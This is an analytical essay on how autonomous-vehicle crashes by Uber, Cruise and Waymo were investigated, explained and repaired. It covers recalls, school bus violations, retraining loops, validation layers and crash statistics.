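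Volvo and Uber each simulated how the crash might have gone differently. Volvo tested its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. It ran 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

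Uber simulated the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, using its software from September 2018. The new version classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, correctly predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. By then, Uber had changed the software to keep an object's tracking history, allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and brake without its earlier delay. It tested these changes together, so the result doesn't show which of them would have saved her. Uber also had an interest in a good result.

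Written rules explain most of the software's behaviour in the Tempe crash, and Uber's engineers could find and rewrite them. It is less clear why the classification of the victim kept changing. The NTSB says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was outside a crosswalk and its design did not consider jaywalkers. But the same report describes how the software predicted the paths of pedestrians it had recognised away from crosswalks, so it could recognise them there. The NTSB's reason therefore explains the bad forecasts better than the classifications. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes.

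### Cruise in San Francisco: a misread collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. Exponent's engineers interviewed Cruise's staff and spent several days at the company going through the robotaxi's log frame by frame. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

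The robotaxi had been tracking the pedestrian for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. The paths it had predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner only checked whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own, so it didn't prepare for the Nissan hitting her. After that collision, the software tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. About half a second after she landed, the software ordered braking because it had detected something in the space ahead. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

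Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had issued a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact. Yet Exponent's summary says that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, emphasises the calculation and concludes that the car had enough time to stop. I find Koopman's conclusion more convincing because the Nissan hit her two seconds before she landed in the robotaxi's lane. The car would have had to issue the command instantly only if it had waited until she landed there to react.

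The software's response after the impact made the woman's injuries worse. It inferred which part of the car had been hit from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, and the tracked position was wrong, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but its rules for a side collision required it to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the software did not treat the car's position as valid and drove on.

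The car reached 7.7 mph while dragging her. It stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. One side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

Because the collision response followed written rules, Exponent could work out without a simulation whether the car would have responded differently had its software still recognised the pedestrian as a person. It would have chosen the same manoeuvre, because the rules treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person. The choice depended on the software's estimate of her position.

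Cruise said these causes were consistent with its internal analysis. They were specific enough to describe in a recall of 950 vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise's explanation that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path.

The explanation of the learned parts is shallower. Exponent describes the prediction software as an "end-to-end deep learning-based prediction model" and reports what it predicted, but the public version of the analysis does not explain how the model arrived at those predictions. Earlier, while the pedestrian was still crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car had accelerated from about 5 to 13 mph. Koopman attributes this to a learned prediction that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but he points out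 that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

### Waymo in Phoenix: the same mistake twice

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a centre turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind the pickup and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and nobody was injured.

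Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck led the software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) adds that the pickup's rearmost axle was steered at a significant angle, so the pickup didn't follow directly behind the tow truck.

In the second collision, a different car with its own sensors approached the same pickup and made the same kind of mistake, so a passing glitch in one car is an unlikely cause. But the two collisions couldn't show which feature of the scene caused the mistake. The software might have predicted that the pickup would drive in the direction it was facing or straighten up behind the tow truck, or it might have treated the two vehicles as unrelated. Waymo could test these ideas in simulation by turning the pickup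 round, changing its angle or removing the tow truck.

Waymo may have done this, but it has not published the results. It has identified the wrong intermediate output, the predicted motion, and the unusual arrangement that produced it, but has not explained why prediction software that can handle most traffic failed at that angle. In the recall report, the field for the cause contains only "NR", for "not reported". Waymo's later *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) goes further, tracing a fault with school buses to features meant to keep the car from delaying priority vehicles.

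Despite the limited explanation, Waymo began sending a software fix to its cars nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January. But a developer that did not know why the old version failed would be less sure how the new one would handle other awkward loads, such as a boat on a crooked trailer.

### Waymo in Santa Monica: a comparison with a model driver

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

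This comparison is also a counterfactual simulation, but Waymo replaced the software with a model of a human driver, whereas Uber changed the software and kept the road and the pedestrian the same. The model driver loses much less speed because a human needs time to notice a child and move a foot to the brake. A person hit at 14 mph is likely to suffer worse injuries than one hit at 6 mph.

The comparison concerns what happened after the child appeared, but the car's speed before that moment mattered too. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared.

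Approaching about 1 mph slower could have prevented the contact or made it very slight. If a car brakes at a steady rate a over a distance d, its final speed v is given by v² = v₀² − 2ad, where v₀ is its initial speed. The Waymo car slowed from about 17 mph to about 6 mph, so 2ad was about 17² − 6², or 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car that began braking equally hard at the same point but at 16 mph would have stopped, or nearly stopped, by the time it reached the child. The reported speeds are approximate, and the child might have moved differently.

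Waymo's model may be right about how an attentive person would brake from 17 mph, but it doesn't show that an attentive person would have been driving at that speed. According to Axios, Waymo said that the car had performed exactly as planned, but this doesn't explain why 17 mph was the planned speed. The car could have been following a written limit, or the planner could have learned from human drivers how fast to pass a line of parked cars.

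Waymo's statement on its Santa Monica collision with a child does not report any wrong intermediate output. Waymo says the car detected the child promptly, but only the log could confirm this. Waymo told NHTSA, which was investigating the collision, that the child had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* describes growing criticism from labour leaders.

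### Does end-to-end learning make causes harder to find?

In these four events, the public explanations become less detailed over time.

| Event | Written rules or labels at fault | Wrong intermediate output | Unexplained in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Ignored tracking history, no goal of crossing mid-block, delayed braking | Classification and predicted path | Why the classification kept changing |
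| San Francisco, 2023 | Pulling over after a side impact, mislabelled lane edge | Location of the impact | How the learned model made its predictions |
| Phoenix, 2023 | None named | Predicted motion of the pickup | Why the prediction failed |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | None named | None reported | Why the car approached at 17 mph |

Four events with such different investigators are not enough to show whether crashes became harder to explain as developers relied more on learning. The safety board investigated the earliest event, a death, for over a year, while the public accounts of the two Waymo events come largely from the company. Waymo's engineers may know much more than they have published.

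Suppose the car in the Tempe crash had used an end-to-end network. Engineers would still have the video and could still see when the car began to brake. If the network had an output head for objects, they might also see the woman's label change from vehicle to bicycle. But they could not find out from the code whether a new label wipes out the tracking history. They would have to test for this, for example by hiding the bicycle in the video and checking whether the car brakes sooner. They would also have to check whether the planner depended on the label at all, because it might use the embeddings instead, as in UniAD.

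Counterfactual simulation is also harder when a network plans from video. In a modular stack, engineers can correct one entry in the planner's input, such as the location of an impact, and see how the planner responds. With a network that plans from video, they have to generate a realistic new image for every camera at every step, and those images can contain unintended changes, like the stop sign that vanished in Tesla's replay.

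End-to-end training can remove crude hand-overs between modules, like the one that made Uber's software ignore the woman's earlier positions. A single network may also be easier to rerun exactly than dozens of modules that exchange messages at slightly different times. Engineers can therefore still establish what happened and test whether new software would avoid it. They will probably find it harder to explain the original decision, unless the planner produces readable outputs and bases its decisions on them.

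### Who gets to see the evidence

The developer holds the log, and outsiders mostly see what the developer sends them. Companies testing autonomous vehicles in California have ten days to report any collision that causes damage, injury or death. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had received 915 such reports by 9 January 2026.

Since 2021, NHTSA has collected crash reports nationally under its Standing General Order. A 2025 amendment gives companies five days to report the more serious crashes. These reports help NHTSA decide what to investigate. The agency says it began investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after receiving two crash reports under the order and finding two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. But a crash report is a summary and doesn't contain what someone would need to rerun the software.

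People's understanding of the San Francisco crash depended heavily on which part of the recording they saw. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, included in Cruise's filing, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but nobody from the company pointed it out. Internet problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. Journalists saw a version that ended just before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

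NHTSA had a copy of the full video within hours of its meeting, according to Cruise employees. Smith (2024) notes that Cruise also mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to the agency. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead anyone. Cruise had a complete log and a correct technical analysis, but these did not ensure that regulators understood what had happened.

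The NTSB can investigate in more depth because it can legally demand evidence, but it investigates only a small share of road crashes. Uber gave the NTSB a large dataset and played back the sensor readings at its request. Investigators built their own timeline and checked Uber's records of the car's motion against Volvo's, which gave them some protection against errors in either. They still relied on Uber to simulate its new software. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, which may make companies more willing to cooperate.

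The board also publishes supporting documents, including *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual account of how Uber's system worked and its limits. Cruise published Exponent's analysis, but with many passages blacked out to protect confidential business information. The blacked-out passages include much of the description of perception and planning, and the contents of several tables in the section on the car's response to collisions. Outsiders can follow Exponent's reasoning from the false side impact to the pull-over, but they can't check all the rules behind it. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that the data were accurate or complete.

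International rules require cars to record some data, but far less than an engineer would want. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires cars to log events such as the system being switched on, prompting the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre or detecting a collision. These records help establish whether the person or the software was driving. The regulation doesn't require the car to keep the camera images or the network's predictions.

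The European Union requires new cars to have event data recorders, which record data such as speed and braking from the few seconds around a crash. Its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles add recording requirements and make manufacturers report safety-related occurrences to the authorities. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for government inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, and lets the government require companies to collect and share data. Much of the detail depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

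An investigator of the San Francisco crash who had only a UN-style event log could have learned that the software was driving, detected a collision and then began to pull over. The investigator would have needed Cruise's own log to find out that the software had placed the impact on the wrong side of the car.

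## Repairing faults in a learned driver, from school buses to closed freeways

After engineers use a log to find which step went wrong, they still have to correct it. When Uber's engineers learned that their software ignored an object's earlier positions, they could rewrite the rule responsible. A learned planner often has no such rule, so its developer has to change what the network has learned and then find out what else that changed.

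### Waymo's retraining loop

Waymo describes its repairs as a cycle. A model called the Critic reviews records of driverless trips and flags poor driving. Suppose it flags a trip on which a car passed a delivery van so closely that an opening door could have hit it. Waymo then generates a better version of that moment, perhaps a pass with half a metre more room, and uses it as training data for the Driver. Waymo tests the retrained Driver in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked. Waymo releases the new version only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" through its safety framework.

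Waymo used to train mainly on recordings of people driving, but its cars have now covered far more miles without a driver. These driverless trips include off-course positions that recordings of human drivers rarely contain. In a second training loop, which runs entirely in simulation, the Waymo Driver learns by reinforcement from rewards and penalties.

The loop can work even if nobody knows why the car passed the van too closely, because enough examples of wider passes may fix the fault whatever its cause. But the fix may work in fewer conditions than it seems to. If the car misjudged the gap because of the van's long shadow, and most of the new examples show vans at noon, it may still pass too closely in the evening. And if the Critic misses a fault, someone else, such as a passenger or a police officer, has to notice it before it can be repaired.

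### How a repair can cause a new fault

An engineer who raises a minimum clearance written in the code can search for everything that uses that number. After retraining a learned driver, the engineer has no such list of places to check for side effects, but a little mathematics shows how side effects arise.

Suppose training takes one small step to reduce the error on a new example, i. The error on some other scene, j, then changes by about

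Δℓⱼ ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

Here η is the size of the step, and gᵢ and gⱼ are the lists of gradients for the two scenes, with one entry per weight. A step that improves the driving in scene i also improves it in scene j if the dot product gᵢ · gⱼ is positive, and makes it worse there if the dot product is negative. For our car, i could be a wide pass around the van and j a narrow street where the car has to accept a small gap.

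A regression is a fault that appears when a change breaks something that used to work. Waymo's school bus fault was a regression that reached public roads. To limit regressions, engineers keep the old examples in the training data and test each new version on a large set of stored scenes. These tests catch a regression only if the set contains a scene that reveals it.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

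Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Most of the reported violations by Waymo's cars come from Austin, but an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 prompted the federal investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a driverless car approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

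In its recall report, Waymo traces the fault to two parts of its software that worked badly together. The software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

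Each part may have looked sound on its own. Not blocking a bus is sensible, and Waymo presumably expected the new prediction method to be an improvement. To catch the fault before release, its engineers would have needed a test with a stopped school bus in which the new predictions triggered the old feature.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in the number of school buses its cars passed. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The update was meant to stop the software from prioritising getting out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus. Waymo doesn't state whether it rewrote a rule, retrained a network or both, so it isn't clear whether this repair went through the loop described above.

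Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 2 December. By the time the company filed the recall report on 10 December, all 3,067 affected vehicles had the new software. In a statement quoted in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025), the company said it believed the update had meaningfully improved performance.

The Austin Independent School District had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students travel to and from school. NHTSA's defects office director, Tanya Topka, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Some of these may have involved cars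 still waiting for the update.

By January 2026, Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The district told CBS that Waymo had "refused to cease operations" at the requested times. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the events had involved a collision. He said he was confident the cars did better than human drivers, and pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year.

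Peña's comparison may be right, but those numbers aren't enough to establish it. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered.

According to an account held by the Oregon Legislature, Waymo also tested two of its cars in a parking lot with seven real school buses from different manufacturers. Buses of different makes may look different enough to affect a learned detector's performance.

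### The remote assistant who answered "No"

One of the incidents after the update was caused at least partly by something outside the driving software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

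The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Remote assistance staff answer a driverless car's questions from a distance but do not steer it. While the car waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind the Waymo car did the same, and nobody crashed.

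The car's first response was correct, and the agent's answer made things worse. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer or what the agent could see. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks two things at once. A person might answer "No" because the vehicle isn't a school bus or because its signals seem to be off.

Waymo still shares the blame with the agent, because it designed a system in which one mistaken word could send a correctly stopped car past a bus. The company could require a second opinion before a car passes a bus, or stop the car from moving while its software detects an extended stop arm. The second change would let the software overrule people, which is wise only if the software recognises stop arms more reliably than they do.

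Retraining the Driver would help only indirectly. A network that was more certain about the bus might not have requested assistance, but if it had and received the same answer, it might still have driven on. The loop could also mislead engineers, because a Critic given only the video and the car's path could flag this as a planning error. Engineers would need the assistance log to find out that the planner had stopped correctly and then followed the wrong answer.

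More than a month earlier, on 3 December, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

### NHTSA's recall query

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's registry entry *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. This one covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and NHTSA says most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will also try to determine what caused the later incidents. The article cites 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped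 briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix. This shows that a number of violations still occurred, but it doesn't by itself show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Nearly a year then passed before the query, including perhaps 37 weeks of school. If the cars met the same number of buses each school week, the rate of violations could have fallen by about three-quarters and still produced as many incidents after the fix as before it. By January, CBS had counted only a few incidents after the fix, so many of the rest probably came later in 2026, unless NHTSA counts incidents differently.

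The later incidents may have happened because the fix was incomplete and the software still sometimes treats the car as blocking the bus. They may also have other causes, such as a stop arm the car didn't detect or a wrong answer from an agent. In its recall report, Waymo attributed 12 citations to the original fault, the last of them on 14 November 2025. Austin had documented 19 violations by then or soon after. Some of those may not have led to a citation, but Waymo may also have judged that some had a different cause, which the hotfix would not have addressed.

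Neither agency has announced a cause for the later incidents. NHTSA's query was still new in late November 2026, and the NTSB said in January that its investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

### Floods, construction zones and police signals

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. In most of them, its first step was to restrict where the cars could drive.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio. The car had recognised the hazard, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and in places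 with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA asked it to describe one in an amended report.

The next recall covered 3,871 vehicles and concerned freeway construction zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 instances. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six in Phoenix in April, when its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

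In the same report, Waymo says the software wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception problem, or possibly the result of an outdated map, while entering a recognised zone to avoid another hazard is a mistake in weighing two dangers. Waymo's wording doesn't show how many of the 13 events had each cause, or whether some had both.

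After the May events, Waymo again restricted freeway driving, this time until it could identify and address the root causes. The first version of the recall report that NHTSA published, dated 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. By 2 July, the date of the amended version, Waymo had updated every driverless vehicle. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo had also enabled remote assistance to do more once a car had entered a zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

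About three months later, Waymo cars were entering closed freeway lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reports eight such events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

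Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles on 19 November over the closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it, that there had been no collisions or injuries, and that it was still working on a remedy.

The other recall filed that day also covers 4,488 vehicles and concerns police hand signals. On 8 May an officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that the car stopped at the line. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large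 obstruction.

Waymo has given police directing traffic as an example of what its vision-language model can interpret. In this case, the car evidently responded to the officer's signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of view. Training on more pictures of officers would probably not fix this, because the car needs to keep obeying an instruction from someone it can no longer see. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November.

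| Recall | Vehicles | What went wrong, on Waymo's account | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | The car moved off to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Changed the software |
| Flooded roads, spring 2026 | 3,791 | The car detected the water and slowed but did not stop | Restricted when and where cars drive |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | The car gave other hazards priority, failed to recognise the zone, or both | Restricted freeway driving, then changed the software |
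| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | The car entered a closed lane and continued along it | Stopped freeway driving |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | The car moved off after losing sight of the officer | Changed the software |

Waymo left the cause field blank in its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, but explained part of the cause elsewhere in the form. The school bus report gives the most detailed explanation, identifying the faulty decision and the software release that triggered it, while the flood report describes little more than what the car did.

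Restricting where cars drive is a sound first response when nobody has a tested fix, because it works quickly and doesn't depend on knowing the cause. However, it leaves the fault in the software, and somebody has to predict where the dangerous conditions will occur. In Phoenix, the restriction and later operational measures dealt with planned closures, but within weeks cars in another region entered a construction zone in a different way.

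### Why the faults kept coming back

Waymo's repeated failures in freeway construction zones are the best evidence that it does not understand its software well enough to repair it reliably. It kept cars off freeways to find the root causes, changed the software and put the cars back, but within months they were entering closed lanes again. Its engineers may have missed a cause, or they may have found the causes but made a fix that worked only in scenes like those they had tested. Waymo may also regard the autumn events as a new fault, since it filed a separate recall for them, but the regulator complained of recurring incursions, which suggests that the distinction made little difference, at least to road workers.

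In the school bus case, Waymo's engineers identified a plausible mechanism within a few weeks, down to the decision that sent the car forward. But before the August release, they had not predicted that a new forecasting method would trigger an old feature. Explaining a known failure is usually easier than foreseeing one, because engineers already know which scene to examine.

Another explanation is that roads keep producing rare scenes, often called the long tail, and a developer can fix the car's handling of each one only after it turns up. This fits the police roadblock and the hidden officer. It fits school buses and roadworks less well, since both are common, though a particular combination could still be rare, such as a stopped bus seen from a side street at an odd angle. But every Waymo car of the same generation runs much the same software, so several cars can fail on the same day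 in a scene that one human driver might meet once in a lifetime. The seven cars in the Bay Area may be an example.

Human error explains part of what happened on 12 January. It is a less convincing explanation for the incidents before the fix, because Waymo blamed the software for those. One of the most important unknowns is how many of the later school bus incidents involved an agent.

Recalls may also have risen because people are looking harder for faults. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing them, so the district can document violations that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Waymo found what it calls the first known event of the school bus fault through its own monitoring, without a citation, and it filed the flood recall after describing a single event with an empty car. A company that reported less would appear to have a better safety record. But closer attention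 can't explain why the cars kept passing buses after the fix, and NHTSA's investigation started with a media report.

None of these explanations covers every case. The school bus fault seems to have arisen because developers predicted side effects poorly, and an incomplete repair seems likely in the case of the closed freeways. The later school bus incidents could have several causes.

NHTSA has already requested much of the evidence that would settle the matter. In December 2025 it asked for records of how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version each car was running during an incident, and when the car had requested remote help. Investigators could use the first two to calculate violations per encounter before and after the update. If the rate fell sharply, the fix worked at least in part. They could use the assistance records to separate incidents in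 which a remote agent gave a wrong answer from those in which the car acted without remote help.

NHTSA also asked Waymo for video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, with a short explanation of each decision. Where these left the behaviour "not fully interpretable", it asked for views of whatever else had influenced the car. Investigators could use such views to see whether the software still classified the car as blocking the bus. Waymo's engineers could also replay the later incidents with that classification switched off. If the simulated car then waited, the original fault would still be present. Otherwise, they would need to look for another cause.

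Engineers could test whether rare scenes caused the failures by comparing each failure with the training data and the stored test scenes. A failure in a scene unlike any of them would support the long-tail explanation. If the car failed in a scene much like hundreds it had trained on, the fault would more likely lie in what the network had learned from them. Better detection would be easiest to test with the cameras on Austin's buses, as long as the district checked the recordings the same way each year.

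Engineers should test their own understanding of the system before a release rather than after an incident. They could write down which kinds of scene they expect an update to improve and which it might make worse, then compare the list with what happens in simulation and on the road. For the August 2025 release, a useful list would have included stopped school buses.

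## Judging safety without a full explanation

Engineers can stop a car from following a bad path without knowing why the planner proposed it. Waymo's onboard validation layer is designed to do this. Regulators can also count crashes without examining how the planner makes decisions.

### A check before the car moves

Suppose the planner in a car behind our delivery van proposes to swing out at 8 metres per second along a curve with a radius of 10 metres. A car on a curve accelerates sideways at v²/r, which here is 6.4 m/s², more than many tyres can hold on a wet road. A validation layer can calculate this from the path alone and reject the path. It can also reject a path that crosses a solid line or comes too close to the cyclist. A path that passes every test goes on to the steering and brakes. If the layer rejects a path, the car needs a replacement, which could be the planner's next-best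 path or a stop behind the van. Waymo calls its layer a "hard backstop" in its August 2026 post, but doesn't say what replaces a rejected path or what share of paths the layer rejects.

The same post calls the layer AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", but also says it enforces hard constraints. These descriptions are compatible if learned software supplies the facts and written rules apply to them. For example, a rule against passing a stopped school bus takes effect only after a network has classified the vehicle as a school bus and detected that its signals are on. Alternatively, a network might evaluate the whole trajectory. In that case, only the response to the network's output would be a hard constraint, and engineers would have a second network to explain.

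Safety engineers usually want a checker to be much simpler than the system it checks, because they can test a short list of rules more thoroughly than they can test a planner. Each learned part added to the checker reduces that advantage.

Waymo's cars already had the layer in December 2025, but they still passed stopped school buses in January 2026 and entered closed freeway lanes that autumn. The layer may not have covered those rules, may have failed to recognise the situation, or may have allowed an exception. It is unclear from Waymo's public account of the layer which of these happened.

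### Mobileye's safe distance

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the company published in 2017, is easier to examine because its rules are written as formulas. The best known gives the minimum distance a car should keep behind the vehicle ahead:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The speed of the car behind is vᵣ, and the speed of the vehicle in front is v_f. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, at rate B. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at rate a during that time, and then brakes at the gentler rate b.

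Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 5.25 metres. It then needs 15.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 6.25, so the minimum distance is about 14.1 metres.

Anyone can repeat this calculation and see what it assumes. If the developer assumes its car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum gap falls to about 9.1 metres. The formula can't determine which value is right, because a longer gap also slows traffic and makes other drivers more likely to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want society to be able to see and set this kind of balance.

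### When the perceived scene is wrong

Suppose the vehicle in front is our delivery van, which has stopped, but the perception software estimates that it is still moving at 10 metres per second. The car is 15 metres behind it. The check requires a gap of 14.1 metres, so it accepts the plan. With the correct speed of zero, it would have required 20.4 metres.

In this case the car could still stop in time by braking at about 6.2 m/s², so the cautious assumptions make up for the error. They would not help if the software had missed the van altogether, because the check can't calculate the distance to an object the software hasn't detected. The check can also miss a danger if a forecast is wrong. If a check had used the planner's forecast of the towed pickup's motion in Phoenix, it would probably have accepted the path that hit the pickup.

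How much Waymo's checking layer protects the car depends on where the layer gets its information. Waymo says its foundation model supplies readable outputs and signals for the check, so at least some of that information comes from the same kind of model that produces the trajectory, even though Waymo calls the layer independent.

A developer could reduce shared errors by giving the checker its own perception system, perhaps a simple program that brakes for anything solid in the lidar readings. If two systems each missed an object once in 10,000 encounters and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it once in 100 million. But real errors are often related, because conditions such as heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar at the same time.

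### Waymo's crash figures

Crash statistics measure the safety of the whole car, including perception, the planner, the validation layer and remote assistance. Waymo publishes the largest set on its safety website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
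|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
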